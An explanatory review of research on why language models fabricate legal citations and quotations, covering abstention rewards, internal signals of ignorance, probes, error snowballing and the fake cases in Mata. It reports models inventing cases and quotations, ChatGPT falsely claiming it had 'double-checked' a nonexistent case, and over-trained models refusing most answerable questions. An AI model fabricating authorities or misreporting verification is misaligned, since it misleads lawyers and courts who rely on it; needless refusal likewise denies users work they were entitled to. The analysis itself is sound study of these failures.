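| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first row to the second eliminated about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Moving from the second to the third eliminated more right answers than wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile in legal research if a false citation does much more harm than a missing one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced accuracy relatively little, particularly in larger models.

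A threshold of 50 percent still allows many errors. After training with a score of 0 for abstaining, Llama answered about half the questions in the test without search, and about 40 percent of those answers were wrong. A lawyer would need a much higher threshold, which would mean more refusals.

Training can also push a model too far toward abstention. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen with the same scores of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only false answers and abstentions, so abstentions keep getting the highest score. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that question. Wei and colleagues did not see this, so it must depend on the model, the questions or other details of training.

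They did see something similar with a method that uses sample answers instead of rewards. It finds training questions that a model gets wrong in all 256 attempts, relabels their answers as "I don't know" and trains the model on the result. The trained model abstained on 91 percent of the problems in a school mathematics test and got only 2 percent right, compared with 83 percent before training. It had apparently learned to abstain in general rather than to recognize what it didn't know.

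### Ratings of answers

If raters in post-training prefer a complete answer with authorities to an honest statement that the model cannot provide any, their ratings would encourage fabrication, as accuracy tests do. There is much less evidence for this than for the effect of right-or-wrong grading.

Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gives an abstention any credit. Language models grade its answers from 1 to 10. A fair answer that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 to 6, while one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 to 4. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with hallucinations. They also cite evidence that model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems. An invented case with a convincing summary could benefit from the same weakness, but neither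 the scoring instructions nor the mathematics evidence shows what human raters prefer.

Other evidence counts against this explanation. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Training on human ratings has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions. When Wei and colleagues trained their two models with a standard method based on preference ratings, abstention rose from 15 to about 22 percent for Llama and stayed near 16 percent for Qwen, whereas right-or-wrong grading had almost eliminated it in both. Wrong answers still increased slightly, but the training didn't teach the models to answer every question.

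### Fabrication before post-training

Rewards for answering can't be where fabrication begins, because base models fabricate too, and they have received no such rewards. The pretraining bound implies that even a well-fitted base model will state some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining creates the errors, and they argue that later training fails to remove them because developers judge the results by accuracy.

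The TruthRL figures are consistent with that division. Llama was wrong on 53 percent of the questions before Wei and colleagues trained it, and right-or-wrong grading added only about 10 percentage points. Changing the score for abstention removed about 33 percentage points. Earlier post-training may have contributed to the 53 percent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of earlier rewards. It does show that changing the rewards can prevent many false answers, whatever their origin.

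Rewards for answering may also explain differences between models that the other views don't explain. In the Thai statute test, models of the same size differed more than tenfold in the share of cited sections that didn't exist. Differences in post-training could have caused this gap, although nobody has tested whether they did.

In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But rewarding abstention can teach a model to withhold bad answers and keep good ones only if it has some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Without that signal, the reward would only make the model answer less often.

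## Failure to act on an internal signal of ignorance as the cause

The fifth explanation is that a model often has an internal signal that it has not memorized an answer, but the signal has too little influence on what it writes. A model may internally register a case name as unfamiliar and still supply a volume, page and year. If this is right, developers could prevent many fabricated citations without improving the model's memory, by strengthening the link between the existing signal and declining to answer.

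### How researchers look for the signal

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last layer's hidden state, so an internal signal of ignorance would be a pattern in these numbers.

The simplest tool for finding one is a linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states from answers they have already checked, then fit a weighted sum that comes out high for false answers and low for true ones:

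p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labeled answers, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, or directions, from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognizable meaning. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers can add more of it, which they call steering, or remove it. Removing any part of a model to see what changes is called ablation.

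Most of the studies below use AUROC to measure how well a signal works. For a signal of falsehood, this is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one direction in the models' internal activations that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the first direction, and the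 invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the 2B model on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all, while removing that direction from its weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to answer a question about a player who doesn't exist.

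The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create the signal, and post-training seems to link it to "I don't know". But the link is unreliable, because when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it favored "yes" even for unknown names. The steering was also strong, adding a pattern about twice as large as the hidden state, and it had less effect on the 9B model and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

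A larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has a similar mechanism. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces this reply to a group of "can't answer" features (the paper's term for meaningful directions), which seem to be active by default whenever the model responds as an assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

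On this account, an assistant declines to answer by default, but a familiar name can override that default even if the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer the Karpathy question too.

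Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be very strong to change the output, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. With their method, they find a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Familiar party names

The Karpathy error is like a mismatched case citation in that it attaches a real title to the wrong person. A familiar party's name could cause the same error in law. The fake cases in *Mata* had defendants such as United Airlines, Delta Airlines and China Southern Airlines. If a lawyer asks about *Miller v. United Airlines*, the airline's name might suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model has memorized nothing about the case.

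This is only a hypothesis, because neither study tested case names. Researchers could test it by inventing pairs of cases with the same plaintiff, one against a famous airline and one against an unknown company. If the hypothesis is right, models should decline less often when the airline is the defendant.

Two observations about real cases fit the broader idea that familiarity stops a model from declining to answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wrote 500 prompts about landmark U.S. decisions because models often refused to answer questions about less famous ones. When Dahl and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no examples in the prompt, it produced false quotations only for Supreme Court cases, perhaps because it recognized those cases well enough to attempt a quotation but not to get it right. Neither observation shows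 whether a familiar party is enough to make a model answer when the case itself is unfamiliar.

The hypothesis also doesn't cover prompts that ask for a case supporting a point without naming one, since there is no case name to recognize. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can suppress the "can't answer" features too. A model trained on many texts about airline liability might therefore start citing cases just because the topic is familiar, but this is also untested.

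### Why the signal may lose

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model prefers answering to abstaining just before it writes its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is

Δ(x) = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of any abstention token).

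A positive margin (Δ) means that the most likely answering token is more probable than the most likely abstention token. At a temperature of 1, it is exp(Δ) times as probable. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one question with no answer, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with text that lacked the necessary information. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6 percent of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models carried information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

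A hidden state is the sum of contributions from the model's components, so the margin can be split up in the same way:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x),

where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects a few remaining terms. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the total, had most of the influence on the decision. The ones that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers, and the ones that favored abstaining in later layers. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, even on questions that the model eventually declined. On those questions it then dropped sharply, but on the unanswerable questions that the model answered, the correction was too weak and came too late.

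Making the abstaining components up to three times stronger cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32 to 42 percent. Removing the components that favored answering mostly made the models answer questions they had previously declined, although it should have made them more cautious if the two groups of components simply opposed each other. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. The components that favored answering evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model to give one.

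The best evidence that models fail to use the information they have comes from a small network that the researchers trained to decide when to abstain. It read only the contributions of the selected components. The models' own margins led to the right decision 69.2 percent of the time, and the network raised this to 81.4 percent, a gain of 12.2 points. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32 to about 13 percent. A similar network that read randomly chosen components was right only 69.4 percent of the time, so training on labeled questions alone does not explain the gain. On two sets of questions not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

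Some legal requests resemble these unanswerable questions, such as when a lawyer asks for a decision that no court has made. In many others, a suitable case exists but the model has not memorized it. Nguyen and colleagues' results may not apply to these other requests, because they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Checking a reference after writing it

A model's answers to later questions about a reference may also reveal that the model invented it. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) asked six models for the titles of existing works on 200 computer-science topics and collected 1,000 titles from each. GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, the lowest rate of the six.

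The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without showing it the earlier conversation. They asked directly, up to ten times, whether the work existed. They also asked three times who wrote it and compared the answers, because a model that has memorized a reference should name the same authors each time. For GPT-4, the best direct question separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.878 for the question about authors. The checks worked poorly on the smallest models. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the way models generate text may be at least partly responsible for invented references, since GPT-4 could often tell which of its own titles were real.

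The question about authors failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then all three times named the people who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. There are many more chances for this kind of mistake in case law, because a model could work out an invented case's year and court from the volume and page, and so give the same answers every time. A better check would ask for something arbitrary, such as the last digits of the docket number, but the model may not have memorized that for real cases either. Direct questions are also risky, as Ball found when ChatGPT summarized eight cases that a judge could not find.

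Liu and colleagues ran a related test on legal text by planting errors in real appeals briefs. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors across their whole benchmark, about 26 percentage points more than without the tools. But people wrote the briefs and the researchers planted the errors, so this doesn't show how well GPT-5 recognizes its own fabrications.

### Probes for invented details

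Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude, using web search, labeled each detail as supported or unsupported, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 percent of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small adjustments to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Asking models whether a sentence in their own long answer contained a hallucination gave an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68. The probes therefore detected information that was mostly missing from the models' own replies.

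These results include legal text but don't test fabricated cases directly. The legal prompts asked about the facts of landmark decisions, so many of the errors were invented details about real cases. The better probe reached 0.93 on a test set drawn evenly from medical, legal, citation-focused and biographical prompts, but the researchers don't give a separate figure for the legal ones.

The probes also may not detect ignorance in the model that wrote the text. A probe trained on one model found invented details in another model's text almost as well, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. It may have responded to the reading model's unfamiliarity with a detail, or to kinds of detail that are often false. Either way, a high score doesn't prove that the model that wrote the text had a usable warning signal while generating it.

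Even a signal that works well on average may be too weak to show whether a single citation is real. When Obeso and colleagues set the better probe to flag 10 percent of the true details, it caught 72 percent of the invented ones. If it did equally well on a brief with 100 citations, 10 of them fabricated, it would flag about 7 of the fabricated citations and 9 of the real ones. A lawyer could use the flags to decide what to check first, but would still have to check every citation because about 3 fabrications would go unflagged.

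Using the probe to stop the model from answering also removes right answers. The researchers made Llama 3.3 70B abstain on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Their figures imply that wrong answers fell from 55 to about 10 percent of all questions, while right answers fell from 21 to about 10 percent, so about half the remaining answers were still wrong.

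Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models may have clearer signals, since Nguyen et al., Agrawal et al. and Obeso et al. all found that bigger models generally did better on some version of their tests. If so, the failure to act on the signal would become more important as models grow.

### Errors that look like memories

The main objection to this view is that the signal may track whether a model is recalling something, and a model can recall something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model claiming that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and it uses the same association to answer correctly that he studied there.

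In one study, researchers had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual statements. To sort the errors, they blocked the information flowing from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on an association with the name. Llama made 1,406 of these association errors and 7,381 others. Existing detection methods distinguished the other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs for association errors were only 0.48 to 0.69, sometimes no better than chance. A model trained to decline questions learned to decline 82 percent of those behind the other errors, but only 33 percent of those behind association errors.

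For case law, this supports the earlier suggestion that a model has more difficulty detecting a distorted citation, such as ChatGPT's *Zicherman*, than a wholly invented one, such as *Varghese*. If part of the wrong citation comes from a real association with the case name, the model's hidden state may resemble its state during correct recall. Cheang and colleagues also found that association errors made up about 3 in 10 errors for the most popular subjects, compared with about 1 in 100 for the least popular. Famous cases may therefore produce fewer errors in total, but a larger share of those errors may have no internal signal that reveals them.

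More recent models also make errors when they have the right information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. Each of the 2,925 questions described a scientist and asked which of two similar people fit the description. One fact in each question ruled out the wrong person. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately.

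The models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time. In 36 to 80 percent of those errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4 percent of the time. The models had therefore memorized many of the facts they needed but failed to use them when choosing between two names. Fame didn't explain the errors, since every model was wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

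This failure differs from answering without knowledge, and Hu and colleagues say their test doesn't cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain. Still, a similar failure could produce a distorted citation. When asked, a model might correctly identify *Zicherman* as a Supreme Court decision, but then cite it to an appeals court in the middle of a brief. A warning about missing knowledge wouldn't prevent that error, because the model has the correct information.

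This view also does not explain why the signal has so little influence. Rewards for answering could have made the model less likely to abstain when the signal is present, but none of these experiments tracked that change during training. Timing may also matter. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that internal signs of whether an answer is true come mainly from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, but often from the generated answer when it does not. If that holds for case law, the clearest warning about an unfamiliar case would appear only after the model had begun to write the citation.

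One of the models that Obeso and colleagues adjusted while training a probe was asked about collagen for arthritis. It described several studies and cited them by number, but in the reference list it wrote that it couldn't find them.

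## Left-to-right writing as the cause, and how false quotations arise

The model that cited collagen studies by number wrote the numbers first, then had no references to go with them and could not go back and delete the numbers. According to the sixth explanation, many fabricated cases arise in a similar way. A language model chooses each token to fit the text so far. Once it has begun to name a case, the best fit is the kind of text that would follow the name of a real one, so it adds a court, a holding and perhaps a quotation.

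Lawyers and judges rarely name a case and then say that it doesn't exist, so pretraining teaches a model to predict details after a case name. During pretraining, the text before each token always comes from a document. When the model writes an answer, part of the preceding text is its own output, which may be false, but the model processes it the same way. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

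### One invented sentence

Suppose a lawyer asks a closed-book model for a decision holding that an airline's bankruptcy extends the time limit for suing, and no such decision exists. The model writes, "In Harlow v. Meridian Airways, the Second Circuit held that the limit does not run during a bankruptcy, explaining that 'the stay protects both parties.'" The case and the probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the chance that the model stops at that point and says it knows of no such case.

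| Text so far ends with | What usually follows in legal writing | Chance of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | A case name, or a statement that there is no authority | 0.30 |
| In Harlow v. | The other party | 0.01 |
| Meridian Airways, | A citation or the name of a court | 0.02 |
| the Second Circuit held that | A rule of law | 0.002 |
| explaining that " | A sentence in a judge's style | 0.0005 |

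The model abandons the citation in about 32 of 100 attempts, and in 30 of those it does so before naming anyone. Once it has named someone, every later step is easy to predict. "Held that" is followed by a rule, which the lawyer's request has already supplied. An opening quotation mark is followed by a judge's words, but the model has none to recall, so it writes something a judge might say.

This explains why the model continues, but not why it started with a name in the other 70 attempts. Rewards for answering could account for that, as could a familiar topic.

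### Experiments on errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both now long out of date. They asked the models 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether a list of flights connected two cities, and whether any U.S. senator had represented a given state and attended a given college.

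GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, before any reasoning. GPT-4 was right on only 17 percent of the questions and ChatGPT on 40 percent. Both then produced false claims to support their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equaled 13 × 745, but in a new conversation it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor. When checked separately in this way, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its false claims and ChatGPT 67 percent. This test included only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised the scores.

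Like a request for legal authority, the senator questions ask whether anything meets two conditions. GPT-4 said that a senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. Asked separately, it said that Hale had attended Bowdoin. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, errors on the senator questions disappeared, and errors on the other two sets fell to at most 10 and 30 percent. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

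A more recent experiment measured the effect in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Claude check each claim against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, 29 percent of its claims were unsupported, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. The ratios imply that the rates after an unsupported claim were about 50 percent for the larger model and 80 percent for the smallest.

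Errors may also come in runs because part of a topic is obscure. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by using only answers that contained both kinds of claim. In another test, a stronger model monitored the writing and steered it away from tokens on which the two models disagreed more than usual. Steering only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. This is better evidence of a causal link, although the stronger model may have added some of its own knowledge. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, wrote without reasoning first, and did not answer legal questions.

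Such runs may have another cause besides consistency. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) suggests that once a calculation has gone wrong, a model may make more errors because its text now looks like the work of someone who makes mistakes.

### Whether errors compound with length

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that writing token by token makes long answers unreliable. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, and nothing later can repair the damage, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

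(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1 percent, this is 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.7 percent for 500. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeated the conclusion in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens are "key" tokens, such as factual claims, and that the rest are easy. If k of the n tokens are key, then

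P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. After a wrong key token, later tokens fit the mistake and the answer stays fluent. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis of other work, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities together on one test.

Concentrating errors on a few key tokens does not by itself make a long answer more likely to be correct. If a 1,000-token answer contains 1.5 errors on average, its chance of being perfect is 22 percent when the errors are spread evenly and 21 percent when they all fall on 30 key tokens. Under this model, that chance falls much more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. That may not be true of a legal brief, where twice as many citations means about twice as many names, volumes and pages. If each citation independently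 had a 90 percent chance of being right, a brief with ten would have no citation errors only 35 percent of the time.

This changes if the errors cluster. Suppose 10 percent of citations are still wrong, but they are all in a fifth of the briefs, where half the citations are wrong. Then about 80 percent of briefs have no errors, and the rest have about five each. Snowballing would produce this kind of pattern, although it would also increase the total number of errors.

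A model can sometimes recover from an early error, contrary to the other assumption. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that a model cannot roll back such an error. That is true of the token itself, but the model can still write that it was wrong, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a few cases. A retraction is unlikely in the middle of a brief, because lawyers don't write that way. Retractions are more natural in the reasoning that many current models produce before an answer, and the model can then leave a bad case name out of the final draft.

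Some models also plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line, and that changing those features changed the line. If a model chooses a case in a similar way, it may settle on the case before writing the first token of its name, rather than being forced by that token into the rest of the name. Planning could therefore prevent some errors, while others would occur earlier, when the model chooses the case.

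### The text of the fake *Varghese* opinion

When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce the cases they had cited, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel found that the excerpts superficially resembled real decisions, but he called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese*, "gibberish".

The opinion first describes a suit by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, a passenger whom the airline turned away from an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. This plaintiff files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which liquidates a debtor's property, as a tactical response to losing in the trial court. Later the opinion refers to the plaintiff's Chapter 13 case, which would involve a repayment plan instead. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. The opinion abruptly mentions arbitration and breaks off without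 a conclusion.

These contradictions count against a simple version of the left-to-right view. If each token had to fit everything before it, the plaintiff would have kept one name. The surname, the airline and the legal question stayed the same, probably because the case name and the lawyer's request had fixed them. ChatGPT made up the other details as it went along and did not keep them consistent, whereas a person forging an opinion would probably settle the facts first.

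The panel also fits only in part. Two of its three judges sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but the third, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth. His presence is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems because, according to Elrod, he sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor and did so in a 2018 case.

Earlier words may also explain the odd *Zicherman* citation. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the airline's objection to a passage in which the Eleventh Circuit says it has "previously held" that a bankruptcy can extend the deadline under an older air treaty. A citation following those words should be to an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision. ChatGPT gave the name of a Supreme Court case about air travel and cited it as an Eleventh Circuit one.

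In two of the other fakes, the surrounding text also influenced what the model wrote. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent, perhaps because its own name and citation were the easiest to copy. *Miller v. United Airlines*, supposedly from 1999, gives December 4, 1992 as the date United filed for bankruptcy. United filed in December 2002, too late for a 1999 opinion to mention.

A model given a false case name doesn't always invent details about the case. In May 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese*, giving the full citation. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology for finding no information. The outcome probably depended on the first few tokens the software drew.

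### How false quotations arise

*Varghese* also contains false quotations from real cases. It quotes *El Al v. Tseng* on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, the air treaty at issue in *Mata*. The Supreme Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, before the treaty was signed that May.

A model can memorize a case's citation, and even its holding, without memorizing the opinion's wording, which is only one of many ways to express that holding. LeCun's arithmetic applies better to quotations than to most problems, because one wrong word makes a quotation false and no later word can repair it. The table shows the chance of reproducing a passage exactly at different typical probabilities for the right token.

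| Probability of each right token | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 67% |

A model that has retained only the gist may be near the first row, because a judge could have continued the sentence in several ways. To quote reliably, it needs to be near the last row. Quotation marks and judicial phrasing appear in nearly every opinion, so the model can produce them without having memorized any particular one. In Dahl and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 produced only false quotations once the prompt included examples, which is consistent with this.

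In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), for example, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment (a way of deciding a case without a trial), but that opinion never mentions summary judgment. The brief also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to another case, but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion.

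Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The false quotations survived, and each model received a draft that already presented them as real. An error can become harder to spot as one model builds on another's text. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points as false facts passed through a four-stage chain of models.

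A second ruling from the same court, *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), sorts false quotations into three types. Some rearrange words from the opinion, some put a paraphrase in quotation marks, and others have no basis in the opinion. In one example of a paraphrase, the brief quotes a court as saying that a rule against sham pleadings is "not intended to prevent honest clarifications or refinements". The real passage is longer and clumsier, and refers to "honest complainants" who correct "erroneous allegations". The lawyer denied using AI and blamed paraphrases that staff had failed to replace. The court did not decide who was right, so the ruling is more useful for classifying misquotations than for explaining what causes them.

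The brief in *Fletcher* shows the difference between gist and wording more clearly. Three of its 16 false quotations are versions of one rule from *Fox v. Vice*, which limits a defendant's fees to costs it incurred only because of the frivolous claims. The Supreme Court did adopt that rule, and one version comes close to the Court's actual sentence, but Elrod lists all three as fabricated. The brief also attributes a false sentence about separating fees to *Vaughan v. Lewisville* twice, in almost identical wording. Copying from the earlier text, by a model or the lawyer, would explain the repetition.

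Elrod describes a shift from fake cases to false quotations. The memory explanation would account for this shift if newer models have learned more citations but still lack the exact wording of the opinions. The shift could also result from checking, because fake cases are easier to find than false quotations. Small changes to a quotation are hard to catch even with the opinion available. When Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words of real quotations with synonyms, GPT-5 with search tools detected 82.6 percent of the changes.

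### Why the wording sounds confident

Judges write to settle disputes, so their opinions are full of firm statements about what the law requires. A model that imitates these opinions will sound equally firm. Seven of the 16 false quotations in *Fletcher* contain the word "must". A quotation in which a court was unsure of the rule would be unlike most opinions and of little use to the lawyer who asked for it.

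The text also doesn't show how probable each token was, so a volume number looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.01. Most tokens in a fabricated sentence are easy to predict from grammar and legal convention, so the sentence reads smoothly even if the important ones are guesses. Suppose 18 of 20 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the other two, the volume and page, have a probability of 0.01 each. The geometric mean of all 20 probabilities is still 0.60, although the chance that both numbers are right is 1 in 10,000.

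A model's uncertainty may also be brief. Chakrabarti measured how widely the models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. The spread jumped at the start of an unsupported claim and halved within one token, while the disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Once a model has picked a doubtful name, the words after it can be easy to predict even though the claim is false.

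When a user asks a model whether a citation is real, it generates the answer the same way it generated the citation. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist". Willison points out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything, and suggests that it gave this answer because people so often say this when asked if they are sure.

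## Whether better models and search tools end the fabrication

In 2023, ChatGPT had nothing to check *Varghese* against. Many current products can search, and newer models have memorized more. The six explanations differ on how much a better model should help without search.

On the thin-memory view, fabrication should decline as models grow, because larger models can retain more citations, but the least-cited cases would remain a problem. If rewards are the main cause, models will keep guessing until developers change how they grade answers. Fabrication could then fall quickly, even in models that have learned no new cases. On the statistical view, models can improve as they learn to tell more true citations from false ones, but even a well-calibrated model will still guess at citations its training text never contained. Larger models may also have clearer internal signals that they don't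 know a case, and reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to drop a bad case name. The format view implies only that the remaining fabrications will look as plausible as they do now.

All six views allow large gains from search, since a model can copy a correct citation from the search results.

### Eight ChatGPT models on the same prompts

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. They worked backward from court filings that contained AI fabrications to prompts that might have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It lists the plaintiff's reasons and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

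The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 percent of theirs. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although choosing the best earlier model for the comparison somewhat overstates the evidence.

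Liu and colleagues don't say whether the models could search. They identify the models by the version names that programmers use and mention no search tool in this experiment, so the models probably answered without looking anything up. People using the same models in ChatGPT may have had search, and so may have seen fewer fabrications.

All eight models were at some point the default for free ChatGPT users, so the results may not apply to the stronger models that subscribers get. The results are also no longer current. OpenAI announced another new default for free users, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

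The fall from 25 to 1.23 percent fits the thin-memory view, but the later rise is harder to explain that way, because GPT-5.1 probably didn't memorize less than GPT-4o. Post-training may have made GPT-5.1 more likely to cite cases it couldn't recall, but the experiment didn't test this.

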